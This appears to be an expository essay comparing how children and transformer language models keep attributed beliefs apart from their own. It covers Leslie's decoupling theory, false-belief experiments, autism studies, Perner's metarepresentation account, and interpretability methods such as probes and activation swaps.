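# Own and attributed beliefs: decoupling, metarepresentation and the Belief Box in human minds and language models

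## The problem of representing a belief one does not hold

People can think about what someone else believes, or about something they are only pretending, without coming to believe it themselves. They rely on this ability to follow a novel or guess where a friend will look for her keys. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how the mind does this. More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of large language models have found that the models can also distinguish a character's belief from what a text presents as true.

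In the standard example, a two-year-old pretends that a banana is a telephone, holding it to her ear and talking into it. She has the thought that this banana is a telephone in some form, since it guides what she does with the banana. But she does not come to believe that bananas are telephones, and she may well eat the banana when the game ends.

In *Pretense and Representation*, the psychologist Alan Leslie (1987) asked why pretending does not damage what a child knows. He observed that evolution ought to favor minds that get things right, whereas pretending distorts reality on purpose, and does so at an age when children are still learning what things are. If a child stored "this banana is a telephone" alongside everything else she has learned about telephones, her idea of a telephone would come to include bananas. She could also no longer pretend, because she would believe the banana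 really was a telephone.

Watching other people pretend carries a similar risk. Infants presumably learn what telephones are partly by seeing adults talk into them. An infant who learned in the same way from seeing her mother talk to a banana would end up, in Leslie's words, with "funny ideas about either bananas or mother or both". So the child needs some form of quarantine to keep pretended contents from changing her own beliefs. But she must still be able to think about those contents, or she could neither play the game nor understand her mother's part in it.

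Pretending also differs from making a mistake. Someone who jumps up because they wrongly think they see a spider on the table acts as if a spider were there, but they are not pretending. A pretender sees the actual situation correctly the whole time. Leslie calls this condition "double knowledge", a term he took from the psychologist McCune-Nicolich. Behavior alone often doesn't show whether someone is pretending. A toddler who pushes a toy car along the floor and makes engine noises may be pretending that it is a real car, or may just be showing how one uses that toy. An account of pretense therefore has to describe what happens in the child's mind.

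### Content and attitude

A representation is a part of a cognitive system that stands for something, often outside that system. What it stands for is its content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that any theory of representation should allow for representations that are wrong, as when someone takes a white wall to be red, and for content that includes things that do not exist, such as tree spirits. The content of a thought about a banana that is a telephone is therefore not unusual.

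Pretending and believing are different attitudes that a person can take toward the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a person, A an attitude and P a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses. A child who *pretends* that a banana is a telephone, a confused child who *believes* it and a child who *wants* it to be true have different attitudes toward the same proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions, because a belief is an attempt to get the world right as it is, and desires to commands, because a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied depending on whether the world comes to be as the person wants it.

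Finding a representation in someone's head therefore does not show that they believe its content. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the representational approach, a person believes something only if their representation of it plays a belief-like role. They must be able to use it when reasoning about related matters and working out how to get what they want. The child's thought that the banana is a telephone influences her behavior, but she would not plan on using the banana if she really needed to reach her grandmother.

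In what follows, an *own belief* is what a system takes to be true and relies on in reasoning and action, while an *attributed belief* is what it represents someone else as believing. A single thought can involve both. Suppose a girl thinks that her brother believes the shop is open. Her own belief is that he believes this, and she may act on it by calling him back. She attributes to him the belief that the shop is open, though she may know that it is shut. Leslie's *"Theory of Mind" as a Mechanism of Selective Attention* (2000) shows that attributed pretense and attributed belief can be described in almost the same way. Changing only the attitude turns a description of a mother who pretends, of a banana, that "it is a telephone" into a description of a mother with a false belief.

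### The false-belief task

Psychologists needed a way to test whether children can hold an attributed belief apart from their own. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known method in 1983, the unexpected-transfer version of the false-belief task. In the form that Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, describe, it runs as follows:

1. The child hears that a boy, Maxi, puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and leaves the room to play.
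2. While Maxi is away and cannot see, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer.
3. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks where he will look for his chocolate.
4. The experimenter usually asks control questions too, such as where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it at the start.

A child who says "in the cupboard" has kept the two beliefs separate. She believes the chocolate is in the drawer, but she predicts Maxi's behavior from his belief that it is in the cupboard. A child who says "in the drawer" has used her own belief in place of his.

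With Maxi, the child's own belief leaks into the one she should be attributing to him. Leslie worried about the opposite, that pretended content about the banana would leak into the child's own beliefs. The control question about where the chocolate really is helps to detect a leak from Maxi's belief into the child's own, since a child who had taken over his belief would answer "in the cupboard" to that question too.

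Maxi's belief has to be false for the test to work. If his mother had not moved the chocolate, a child could answer correctly by reporting her own belief about where it is, without considering Maxi's.

Wimmer and Perner told children two stories of this type. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reproduces, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Forgetting explains only a small part of the errors, since the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly failed to remember the original location in only about 20% of cases.

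Later work found the same pattern, but with children typically succeeding earlier, at around four or five. Wellman and colleagues combined 178 studies and found that children go from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, across several countries and many versions of the task. A child who did not understand the question and guessed between two places would be right about half the time. But many three-year-olds consistently choose the drawer, which suggests that they are answering from their own knowledge of where the chocolate is.

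However, failing the task is weaker evidence than it looks. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task would be difficult even for a child who fully understood that beliefs can be false. She has to follow two characters, work out what one of them could not have seen, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. Some researchers have claimed that infants already understand false beliefs, but according to the theory-of-mind entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this claim is contentious and most researchers still think that children reach this understanding in the preschool years.

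A person's own past beliefs raise the same difficulty as Maxi's. In another version of the task, a child sees a crayon box, opens it and finds birthday candles. The experimenter then asks what she thought was inside before she opened it. She no longer believes that the box holds crayons, so to answer correctly she has to represent a belief she does not hold. Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference between questions about oneself and questions about others. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, reanalyzed a larger literature along with data from more than 1,200 children and found that three-year-olds did better on their own earlier belief, while older children did better on the other person's. Young children also get questions about their own earlier beliefs wrong, so neither result suggests that children simply read off those beliefs by looking inward.

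### What happens inside a transformer

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) applies a similar test to language models, using two-sentence texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with *blue* and "In fact the cup is" with *red*. The order of the two sentences varies, so a model cannot succeed by always repeating the last color mentioned.

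Language models of this type are transformers, neural networks that take in a text and compute how likely each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) is. They are trained largely to predict the next token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) emphasize in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this description leaves open how a model predicts well. A model could in principle rely on shallow word statistics, or it could build an internal record of who believes what. To find out, researchers have to examine the computation itself.

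For every token in the text, a transformer maintains a long list of numbers, the *residual stream* at that position. The list begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. The model then passes it through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, in slightly different notation, as

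h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the list at one position after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of attention in that layer, and f(l) is the contribution of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Since layers add to the stream, later layers can draw on what earlier ones put there. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position. Researchers refer to such numbers as the model's *activations*.

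*Attention* is the part that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how relevant each earlier position is and brings in a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance. No position receives information from later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole text.

To answer the question about Anna, the model must produce the color at the final "is" of "Anna thinks the cup is", but the words "blue" and "red" appear earlier in the text. Attention has to move information about the right color to that position, and something in the activations has to determine which color is right.

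### Present information and used information

A *linear probe* tests whether a model's activations contain a piece of information. Researchers run the model on many texts for which they know the answer to a question, for instance whether Anna believes the cup is blue or red. They record the activations at a chosen layer and position and train a simple classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If it classifies new texts correctly, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

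A researcher with a linear probe may find information that the model does not use. The researcher is then like the onlooker in an example that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses to make a point about representation in general. The onlooker can learn a tree's age by counting its rings, but nothing in the tree reads them.

To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the *interchange intervention*, in which researchers run the model on an original text and an altered one, then run the original again with some of its activations replaced by the corresponding ones from the altered text. Steele and colleagues give a simple case. The model receives "Anna believes the cup is blue" and, asked what Anna thinks, answers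 *blue*. The researchers then copy in a small part of the internal state from a matching text about a red cup at the moment of answering, and change nothing else. The answer changes to *red*. That part of the state therefore affects the model's answer, which a probe could not have established.

Other interventions turn a part of the state up or down. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers raised a pattern of activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum. The model then described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the pattern was more than a "passive correlate" of bridge-related text.

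A successful swap does not prove that the model normally uses the replaced numbers in that way, because a researcher with enough freedom to choose which numbers to replace may find a combination that changes the answer anyway. To guard against this, Steele and colleagues use only a simple kind of slice and compare its effect with that of random slices. For the part that selects between Anna's belief and reality, they also check that removing it disrupts ordinary runs without any swaps.

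The swap shows that part of the model's state contributes to its answers about Anna. It does not show that the model itself takes the cup to be any color, and Steele and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether such states count as beliefs. A state can affect behavior without being a belief, as when the child's thought about the telephone affects what she does even though she does not believe the banana is one.

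We can compare these findings with three accounts of the human ability: Leslie's decoupling account of pretense, Perner's account of representing a belief as a representation, and the account by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, which uses a "Belief Box" and a "Possible World Box". Which of these mechanisms, if any, has an analogue in transformers? If one does, what would that show about whether a language model has beliefs of its own?

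## Leslie's decoupling account of pretense

On Leslie's account, pretense uses copies of mental representations, so it doesn't disrupt the pretender's own beliefs. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone copies her representation of the banana and alters the copy. The altered copy doesn't have the usual effects on her beliefs, and the original is unchanged, so she still knows that she is holding a banana. Leslie calls this *decoupling*. He combines it with a more controversial claim, that the child also represents herself or another person as pretending that the banana is a telephone.

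### Representational abuse

A *primary representation*, in Leslie's terminology, describes the world directly and literally. Perception produces such representations, and a child's general knowledge about cups and telephones consists of them too. Leslie argues that pretend contents cannot be primary representations:

1. A pretender has double knowledge: she represents one situation both as it is and as the pretense has it.
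2. Both representations concern the same things. The child pretends of this particular shell that it is a cup.
3. If both were primary, both would describe the shell literally. Her symbol for cups would then apply to the shell in just the way it applies to cups.
4. Every episode of pretending would therefore change what some symbol means. Leslie calls this *representational abuse*.
5. Pretending does not in fact ruin children's concepts. The mind must therefore mark pretend contents off from primary representations.

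The damage would also extend from the names of objects to words for their properties. If a child pretends that an empty cup contains water, "empty" would come to apply to cups with water in them, and she could no longer infer that an empty cup has nothing in it. If she pretends to have a spoon when there is none, her symbol has no object to refer to.

Leslie directed this argument at earlier theories of play. When an infant pretended that her mother's hair was a cat, Jean Piaget described her as first making a symbolic identification, "hair = cat". Taken literally, the equation means that hair is a cat. Leslie grants that Piaget did not mean this, but he thinks that Piaget and others failed to explain how the pretend representation actually relates to the ordinary one.

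The argument depends mostly on step 3, which assumes that applying a symbol in play would create the same link as applying it in earnest, unless something prevents this. A critic who replies that something obviously does prevent it has accepted the conclusion that the mind keeps the two uses apart. *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense* (Friedman and Leslie, 2007) points out that even the main rivals of Leslie's theory include some form of decoupling. These rivals disagree with Leslie about what else a pretender needs.

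### A match with belief reports

Philosophers have long known that sentences about what people believe have odd properties. Leslie noticed that three of these properties correspond to the three basic forms of pretense.

| Form of pretense | Example | Feature of belief reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object substitution | A child pretends that a shell is a cat. | Opaque reference: two names for the same person are not interchangeable. | Sarah-Jane may believe that the prime minister lives at No. 10 without believing that Mrs. Thatcher does, although in 1987 they were the same person. |
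| Pretend properties | A child pretends that a doll's clean face is dirty. | No entailment of truth | "John believes the cat is white" leaves open whether the cat is white. |
| Imaginary objects | A child pretends that a spoon is there when there is none. | No entailment of existence | "Jacqueline believes the king of France is bald" can be true although France has no king. |

Leslie proposes that pretending and talking about beliefs both depend on the same kind of internal representation, in which the normal relations of reference, truth and existence do not hold. This would explain why pretense takes exactly these three forms. In *Pretending and believing*, Leslie (1994) adds that it would also explain why the forms appear together in development instead of one after another.

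The match is better evidence for decoupling than for the claim that young children who pretend understand minds. By Leslie's own account, counterfactual reasoning suspends the same three relations. Someone who works out what would have happened if the shop had been open need not be thinking about anyone's attitude. So a child's pretense could show all three features even if she doesn't represent anyone as pretending.

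### Copies in quotation marks

Leslie models decoupling on quotation. Someone who writes *John said, "The king of France is bald"* reports a sentence without asserting it. Leslie supposes that the mind has a counterpart of quotation marks. A child who sees a banana has the primary representation *this is a banana*. She copies it inside the marks and can then change the copy to "this banana is a telephone". This would be nonsense as a literal description, but inside the marks it does not describe the world. The unquoted original still affects her thinking as usual.

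The marks do not record whose pretense it is. For this Leslie adds one more element, PRETEND, which stands for a relation between an agent and a content. (The capitals indicate a concept in the child's mind, as opposed to an English word.) The complete structure is

PRETEND(agent, "decoupled expression", primary expression)

When a girl sees her mother talking into a banana, she forms the representation PRETEND(mother, "it is a telephone", this banana). The last term is an ordinary primary representation of the object in her mother's hand. Leslie's original notation also put the banana inside the quotation marks, but Leslie and Frith (1990) moved it outside in *Prospects for a Cognitive Neuropsychology of Autism* to show that the pretense concerns a real object.

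Leslie uses the word *metarepresentation* for this whole structure, in which a decoupled representation is tied to an agent and an attitude. Perner uses the word only for representing something as a representation.

The child uses the same concepts inside the quotation marks as outside them, so she needs no separate set for play. When she pretends to hold a telephone, she uses her ordinary concept of a telephone and therefore knows that one talks into it.

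### The empty cup

A mechanism that Leslie calls the *decoupler* builds these structures. It has three parts:

- The *expression raiser* copies a primary representation and places the copy inside the marks.
- The *manipulator* alters the copy, using information and rules of inference from memory, and adds the agent and PRETEND.
- The *interpreter* connects the result to the scene in front of the child. It also retrieves further knowledge for the manipulator and passes finished representations to memory.

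Leslie illustrates them with a child who has an empty cup on a dry table and pretends that it contains tea:

1. Perception supplies the primary representations *this cup is empty* and *this table is dry*.
2. The expression raiser copies the representation of the cup.
3. The manipulator draws on the child's knowledge that cups can hold tea and produces *I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea"*.
4. The interpreter ties this to the particular cup on the table.
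5. The child turns the cup over. From general knowledge the interpreter retrieves the rule that liquid pours out of an upturned container and wets whatever it lands on.
6. The manipulator applies the rule inside the marks, which gives "tea pours out" and then "this table is wet".

Leslie's principle is that inference preserves whether a representation is primary or decoupled. The child uses the same rule about liquids as at real meals, but here she applies it to a decoupled representation of tea, so her conclusion that the table is wet is also decoupled. She still believes that the table is dry, and does not conclude that she needs a cloth.

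But she really does turn the cup over. In Leslie's model, the element UPTURN serves both as a rule about what follows and as a command to her motor system. Nichols and Stich later objected that this does not explain why pretenders act out their pretense at all.

Leslie calls step 4 *anchoring*. A decoupled expression no longer refers to anything by itself, so the interpreter has to link it to part of a primary representation. Leslie tentatively suggests that the interpreter searches for the closest match in form. With the cup this is easy, because the pretense began with a copy of what the child sees. But if she starts from a memory of her birthday party and pretends that there is a cake, she may have to search the room for something to serve as the cake. A pretense she remembers from another day, such as teddy being ill, may have no anchor if teddy is elsewhere. Leslie thinks these difficulties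 may explain why children who reenact a remembered pretense sometimes reject the props an experimenter offers.

Anchoring also prevents a contradiction. The words "this empty cup" only pick out which cup the child means, so she is not pretending that the cup is both empty and full of tea. Leslie and Frith describe an inference mechanism that checks for contradictions separately inside and outside the quotation marks. It finds none in *I pretend the empty cup "it is full"*, but it finds one inside the marks in *I pretend the cup "it is both empty and full"*.

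Leslie tested whether children make such inferences with ten two-year-olds, aged 26 to 36 months. Each child "filled" two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back and asked which cup was full and which was empty. Both cups had been empty throughout, yet all ten children chose correctly, a result that guessing would produce about once in a thousand times. In another episode, a toy seal emptied a "full" cup over a toy pig's head. Asked what had happened, one child wiped the pig with a tissue, and another said "he got wet". Only two children failed any question during the session, either by saying "don't know" or by staying silent.

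The upturned cup was empty both in the game and in reality, so the children were pretending something true. Pretend contents are usually false, but Leslie concludes that they do not have to be. He cites the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's case of two sisters whose favorite game was to pretend to be sisters.

The experiment is good evidence that two-year-olds apply real-world knowledge within a pretense and keep what they infer separate from their own beliefs. It is less clear that they thought of the experimenter as pretending, because they could have passed by following what was true in the game. Paul Harris and Robert Kavanaugh replicated and extended the study but drew different conclusions from Leslie's.

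### One mechanism for oneself and for others

In Leslie's account, a child uses the same kind of representation to pretend and to understand someone else's pretense, and only the agent changes. She guides her own play with *I PRETEND this banana "it is a telephone"* and understands her mother's with *mother PRETENDS this banana "it is a telephone"*. Understanding her mother's pretense is harder in one respect, because she has to work out its content. She starts from a literal representation of her mother talking to a banana and has to notice the similarity between bananas and telephones. Her mother usually helps by exaggerating her gestures or by saying that the banana is a telephone.

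If one mechanism lets children both pretend and recognize pretense in others, the two abilities should develop together. Leslie argues that they do, between about 18 and 24 months. Friedman and Leslie cite simple tasks in which children recognized pretense at 15 or 16 months, and they allow that recognition might come somewhat before pretend play, since acting out a pretense also requires planning. A period in which children pretend alone but cannot yet recognize or share the pretense of others would count heavily against the theory, but according to Friedman and Leslie, observational studies have not found one.

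### The two-year gap

If two-year-olds can already form metarepresentations, it is puzzling that they fail false-belief tasks until they are about four. In the 1987 paper, Leslie answers that understanding a false belief takes much more inference than understanding pretense. A pretender decides what to pretend and usually makes it obvious to others, but people don't signal that they hold a false belief. To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, a child has to work out what he could and could not see, infer from that what he believes, and then infer what he will do.

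Leslie supports this with an experiment by Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer, who showed three-year-olds a tube of Smarties, a British candy, that turned out to contain a pencil. Most of the children could report afterwards that they had expected Smarties, but nearly half said that a friend who had not looked inside would think it held a pencil. Leslie concludes that three-year-olds can represent a false belief but do not understand how people come to have one. Sobel's finding that three-year-olds do better on questions about their own earlier beliefs than about other people's beliefs fits this explanation, but Wellman and colleagues found no such difference.

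Leslie's later work shifted the emphasis to choosing among possible beliefs. *Core mechanisms in 'theory of mind'*, by Leslie, Friedman and German, describes two systems. A *theory of mind mechanism* provides concepts such as PRETEND and BELIEVE and candidate contents for another person's belief. A *selection process* then picks one of the candidates. Since most everyday beliefs are true, the default choice is the content that the child herself takes to be true. In a false-belief task the child has to suppress this default, and three-year-olds are not yet good at suppression in general.

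Several results support this account. The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik replaced the person in the story with a Polaroid camera, which photographs an object before someone moves it. Leslie reports that three-year-olds also fail when asked about the out-of-date photograph, so their difficulty is not limited to beliefs. Three-year-olds do better on the standard task when the experimenter asks where the character will look *first*, which may draw their attention to the original location.

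Even children who pass the standard task can fail when they have to suppress more than one thing. Leslie and colleagues used a version in which Sally wants to leave a piece of fish under one of two boxes, but not the one with a sick kitten. While she is away, the kitten moves to the other box. Sally will avoid the box where she thinks the kitten is, so she will go to the one where it really is. Only about 35% of four- and five-year-olds who had passed the standard task predicted this. Adding "first" to the question helped here too. In one comparison, 71% of the children passed with the added word, against 25% with the ordinary wording.

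Leslie and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two acts of suppression, one for Sally's false belief and one for her wish to avoid the kitten. In the model that best fits children's answers, these happen at the same time and cancel out, which leaves the kitten's true location as the leading candidate. To test the model, the researchers added a third box that was an equally good place for the fish. Among six-year-olds who could pass the two-box version, 93% still chose the box with the kitten, as the model predicts. Adults tend to choose the third box, and it is unclear why.

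These experiments show that setting aside one's own belief is hard even for children who know that beliefs can be false, but they do not show that three-year-olds already have the concept of belief and merely cannot use it, because a child without the concept would also answer from her own knowledge. Leslie and colleagues support the claim that the concept is present early with studies in which 15-month-old infants seem to expect people to act on false beliefs, but that evidence is disputed.

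### The 1985 autism study

Autistic children rarely engage in pretend play, even compared with other children of the same mental age. Leslie thought they might have a specific difficulty with decoupling. If so, they should also have trouble understanding false beliefs, whatever their general intelligence. Children with Down syndrome pretend about as much as their mental age would suggest, so they should not have this trouble.

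Simon Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith tested this prediction in 1985 with a version of Wimmer and Perner's task in which two dolls, Sally and Anne, and a marble take the place of Maxi, his mother and the chocolate. According to Leslie, the three groups were:

- children without a diagnosis, about four and a half years old, of whom 85% passed;
- children with Down syndrome, with a mean age of 11 and a mean IQ of 64, of whom 86% passed;
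- autistic children, with a mean age of 12 and a mean IQ of 82, of whom 20% passed.

The autistic children who failed pointed consistently to where the marble really was. Every child in the study answered the control questions correctly, so the failures did not come from forgetting what had happened. Low general intelligence cannot explain them either, since the group with Down syndrome had a lower average IQ and did far better.

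Later studies found the same pattern. Leslie and Frith report that when people rather than dolls acted out the story, 28% of autistic children passed, compared with all the children in a group with language impairments. In the Smarties task the figures were 17% and 92%. Autistic children do well on the question about the out-of-date photograph and fail mainly the one about belief, whereas three-year-olds fail both. Leslie takes this to mean that the selection process is still immature in three-year-olds but relatively intact in autistic children, whose theory of mind mechanism is impaired.

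The minority who passed are hard to explain if autistic children cannot decouple at all. Baron-Cohen later gave ten autistic people who could pass the Sally task a harder one, about what one person thinks that another person thinks. None of them passed, compared with six of ten adolescents with Down syndrome. Leslie and Frith therefore describe a severe delay, with some further impairment in many cases. Leslie had suggested that the expression raiser might be faulty, but the revised notation made that component less necessary, and their broader hypothesis refers only to difficulty in forming and processing metarepresentations. The problem could lie in the decoupled contents, the attitude concepts or the inferences. The 1985 study supports a link between pretending and understanding beliefs, but it does not show which part of Leslie's mechanism provides the link. We also do not know why many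 different genetic causes should affect theory of mind in the same way, a question that The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* counts as part of the study's legacy.

### Does a pretender need the concept PRETEND?

In *Pretense and Representation Revisited*, Leslie (2002) holds that the human ability to pretend consists in using the concept PRETEND, so a child cannot pretend before she has that concept. Pretending would then differ from believing, since infants and monkeys presumably have beliefs without having the concept of belief.

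Leslie presents this as an empirical claim. Evolution could have given us a special way of processing pretend contents, with the concept of pretense arriving later. His main evidence against this possibility is that pretending and recognizing pretense appear together. A separate processing mode and the concept might happen to develop at the same time, but he prefers to explain both abilities with the concept alone.

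His other argument is about control. We pretend on purpose and know that we are doing it, whereas we don't choose our beliefs. Leslie argues that a child must represent tying her laces as her goal in order to tie them deliberately. She must likewise represent pretending as her goal in order to pretend deliberately, and this requires the concept PRETEND.

This argument is weaker than the one from development. A baby who deliberately crawls to a toy has to represent reaching the toy, but she probably does not need a concept of crawling. Similarly, a child who talks to a banana might aim to make a telephone call in the game without classifying what she does as pretending.

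On Leslie's account, a two-year-old can have the concept PRETEND without knowing that pretending is a mental state. This matters for a well-known experiment by Angeline Lillard, which Friedman (2013) describes in *How Do Children Represent Pretend Play?*. Children hear about Moe, a troll who does not know what a kangaroo is but hops like one. Many four- and five-year-olds say that Moe is pretending to be a kangaroo. Lillard concluded that they think of pretense as behavior and overlook the mental states behind it.

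Tim German and Leslie responded with a similar story about belief. In it, a bag hops because there is a rabbit inside, and a troll who has never heard of rabbits sees the bag hopping. Many children between four and six said that the troll thinks there is a rabbit in the bag. Many of these children could pass a false-belief task, so they did not lack the concept of belief. They had failed to connect believing with knowing, and the children in Lillard's study may likewise have failed to connect pretending with knowing.

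The reply succeeds against Lillard's inference, but it makes Leslie's claim harder to test. If children can have the concept PRETEND while misjudging who is pretending and what pretending requires, such mistakes cannot show that they lack it. The case for crediting them with PRETEND then depends on whether a simpler concept could explain the same behavior.

### The "as-if" alternative

Several of Leslie's critics, including Lillard, Perner, and Nichols and Stich, have proposed a simpler concept of this kind. They hold that a young child who sees her mother talking to a banana does not attribute an attitude to her mother. According to Nichols and Stich, the child thinks only that her mother's behavior would be appropriate if the banana were a telephone. Friedman and Leslie argue that this description includes some behavior that isn't pretense and excludes some that is.

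The critics' "as-if" description of pretense covers too much, because people often behave as would be appropriate if something false were true without pretending. A mother who mistakes a candle for an apple and bites into it behaves as would be appropriate if it were an apple. When she draws with charcoal, she behaves as would be appropriate if the charcoal were a crayon. If children understood pretense this way, they should see it nearly everywhere, and there is no evidence that they do. Exaggerated gestures and knowing smiles help children recognize pretense, but they make the problem worse for the critics. People don't normally slurp theatrically from a real cup, so a theatrical slurp fits the "as-if" description less well than an ordinary sip would.

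The description covers too little because much pretend play does not resemble behavior that would be appropriate if the pretense were true. A child who pretends that a pencil is a car pushes it along the table and says "vroom". If the pencil really were a car, she would get in or look out of the window, and she would not make the engine noise herself. Friedman and Leslie propose instead that an observer represents her as pretending of the pencil that it is a car and of the sound that the car is making it.

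They also consider a proposal by Hannes Rakoczy, Michael Tomasello and Tricia Striano that children see pretense as *intentionally* acting as if something were so. However, someone who puts up an umbrella in the rain is intentionally acting as if it is raining, but is not pretending.

Friedman and colleagues later tested the point about sounds. An experimenter and a teddy bear each had a box, and the experimenter asked two- and three-year-olds to put a block "in my box". When she spoke normally, the children put the block in her box. When she used a gruff voice and jiggled the bear, they put it in the bear's. In one version she moved the bear even when she spoke normally, and the children still chose her box, so the movement alone did not guide them. A child who attended only to the experimenter's actual behavior would have had no reason to treat the bear as the speaker. The result also counts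 against Harris and Kavanaugh's alternative account, in which children merely label an object with a make-believe property, such as "this cup contains make-believe tea". A label on the bear does not explain why children would treat the experimenter's words as the bear's.

These are serious problems for the "as-if" description as Nichols and Stich formulated it, though a critic could try a better description. Leslie's theory also avoids some of these problems by being less specific. The "as-if" theory makes definite predictions about what children will take for pretense, which is partly why it makes wrong ones. Friedman and Leslie say that the child forms and tests hypotheses about whether someone is pretending, but they leave it to future research to find out which cues she uses.

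Friedman has since come to doubt that pretending is a mental state. Someone who sits quietly reading can believe there is juice in a cup, or want some, but he is not pretending there is juice unless he does something to convey it. Friedman compares pretending to drawing, in which a person produces something meant to represent something else. On this view, a child who watches her mother with the banana still needs a concept of pretending and still has to work out what her mother intends to represent. But PRETEND would then be a concept like DRAW or SAY, and a two-year-old's use of it would be weaker evidence that she is close to understanding belief.

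## Perner's account of representing a belief as a representation

Josef Perner, who devised the Maxi task with Heinz Wimmer, agrees with Leslie that a pretending child keeps two versions of a situation apart, but they disagree about what else she understands. Leslie thinks a two-year-old who follows her mother's game with the banana already forms a metarepresentation, because she ties a decoupled content to an agent and an attitude. Perner reserves the word for representing something *as a representation*. He thinks children cannot do this until they are about four, when they also begin to pass false-belief tasks.

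### Models and models of models

Perner uses "representation" to mean the thing that represents, not what it represents. Leslie quotes his example of a picture in *How to acquire a ‘representational theory of mind’*. The picture itself is the representation, and the scene it shows is its content. To understand the picture as a representation, a child must also connect it with the thing it is a picture of. She must understand, in Perner's words, that "something (referent) is apprehended (represented) as something (sense)".

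Suppose a cartoonist draws a thin senator as a fat man. A child who sees a fat man in the drawing understands its content. If she also realizes that the drawing is of the senator and shows him as fatter than he is, she understands it as a representation. Error is central to Perner's account because a representation can be wrong only if it is about something and shows that thing as it isn't. A child who understands that Maxi's belief is wrong therefore has to keep track of both what the belief is about and how the belief represents it.

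Perner distinguishes three levels:

- *Primary representation.* In their first year, infants have a single model of their surroundings, which they update as things change. When a baby sees a ball roll off the rug, her model now has the ball on the floor, and the old location is gone.
- *Secondary representation.* During the second year, children begin to keep other models alongside this one. A child can have one model in which she is holding a banana and another in which she is holding a telephone.
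- *Metarepresentation.* From about four, children can also represent how a model relates to the situation it describes. A child who understands Maxi's mistake represents his belief as being about the chocolate's real location and as getting that location wrong.

Someone can have several models without having a model of a model. A child who remembers yesterday's tower and sees the blocks on the floor today has two models of the same blocks. She needs to know which one describes the present, but neither is a mistaken version of the other. Perner (1991) makes the same distinction for pictures in *Understanding the Representational Mind*. Children use pictures long before they understand, at around four, that pictures represent things.

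### Why pretense comes first

A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone needs two models and has to know which one describes reality. Nobody in the game takes the pretend model for the truth, so she doesn't need the idea of a wrong model. She can also follow her mother's pretense by connecting her mother with the pretend situation and expecting her to act accordingly.

On Perner's view, the child cannot handle Maxi in the same way, just by connecting him with a situation in which the chocolate is in the cupboard. Maxi wants his real chocolate, which is in the drawer. If the chocolate is in the cupboard only in some other situation that Maxi has in mind, the child cannot infer where he will go for the real chocolate. She has to realize that Maxi takes the cupboard situation to be the real one.

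In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer suggest that three-year-olds cannot assign conflicting truth values to propositions. The child knows that "The chocolate is in the cupboard" is false, but Maxi thinks it is true. Pretense involves no such conflict, since mother and child agree that the banana is not really a telephone.

The same idea explains a difference in how young children understand seeing, which Doherty and Perner describe in *Mental files*. Very young children know that someone on the other side of a wall can see the dog on that side but not the cat on the child's own side. But children are around four before they understand that, when a drawing of a turtle lies between two people, one may see it standing on its feet while the other sees it lying on its back. Unlike the people on either side of the wall, these two see the same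 animal and would disagree about whether it is on its back.

### Prelief

Three-year-olds often see people act on false beliefs. In *Prelief* (1994), Perner, Baker and Hutton proposed that children this age make sense of such actions with a concept that does not yet separate pretending from believing. A child with this concept understands that someone is acting according to a situation that isn't the real one, but she does not distinguish a person who does so knowingly from a person who is mistaken.

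A girl who puts a carrot into an empty rabbit hutch may be pretending that the rabbit is there, or she may not have seen it escape. An adult would want to know which. A child who has only prelief does not distinguish the two, because either way the girl is acting as if the rabbit were in the hutch.

This concept would not help a child much in predicting what Maxi will do. It lets her make sense of odd behavior she is already watching, but gives her no reason to expect a boy who wants real chocolate to act on anything but the real situation. So she could accept that the girl is feeding a rabbit that isn't there and still predict that Maxi will go to the drawer.

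Some theorists have argued that people must understand that they are not mistaken in order to pretend. Perner can reply that a pretender must not be mistaken, but that she need not understand what being mistaken is. If she knows that the banana is a banana, she is not mistaken. A harder problem for prelief is that it identifies pretense by how people act. Friedman and Leslie's example of the child who pushes a pencil along and says "vroom" therefore counts against it, as it does against other "as-if" descriptions.

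*Let's pretend* gives pretense a more active role in development. Children understand sentences of the form "she pretends that ..." well before they pass false-belief tasks. The article argues that understanding these sentences teaches children the grammar they will need for "she thinks that ..." and familiarizes them with mental representations that do not match reality.

### What changes between three and four

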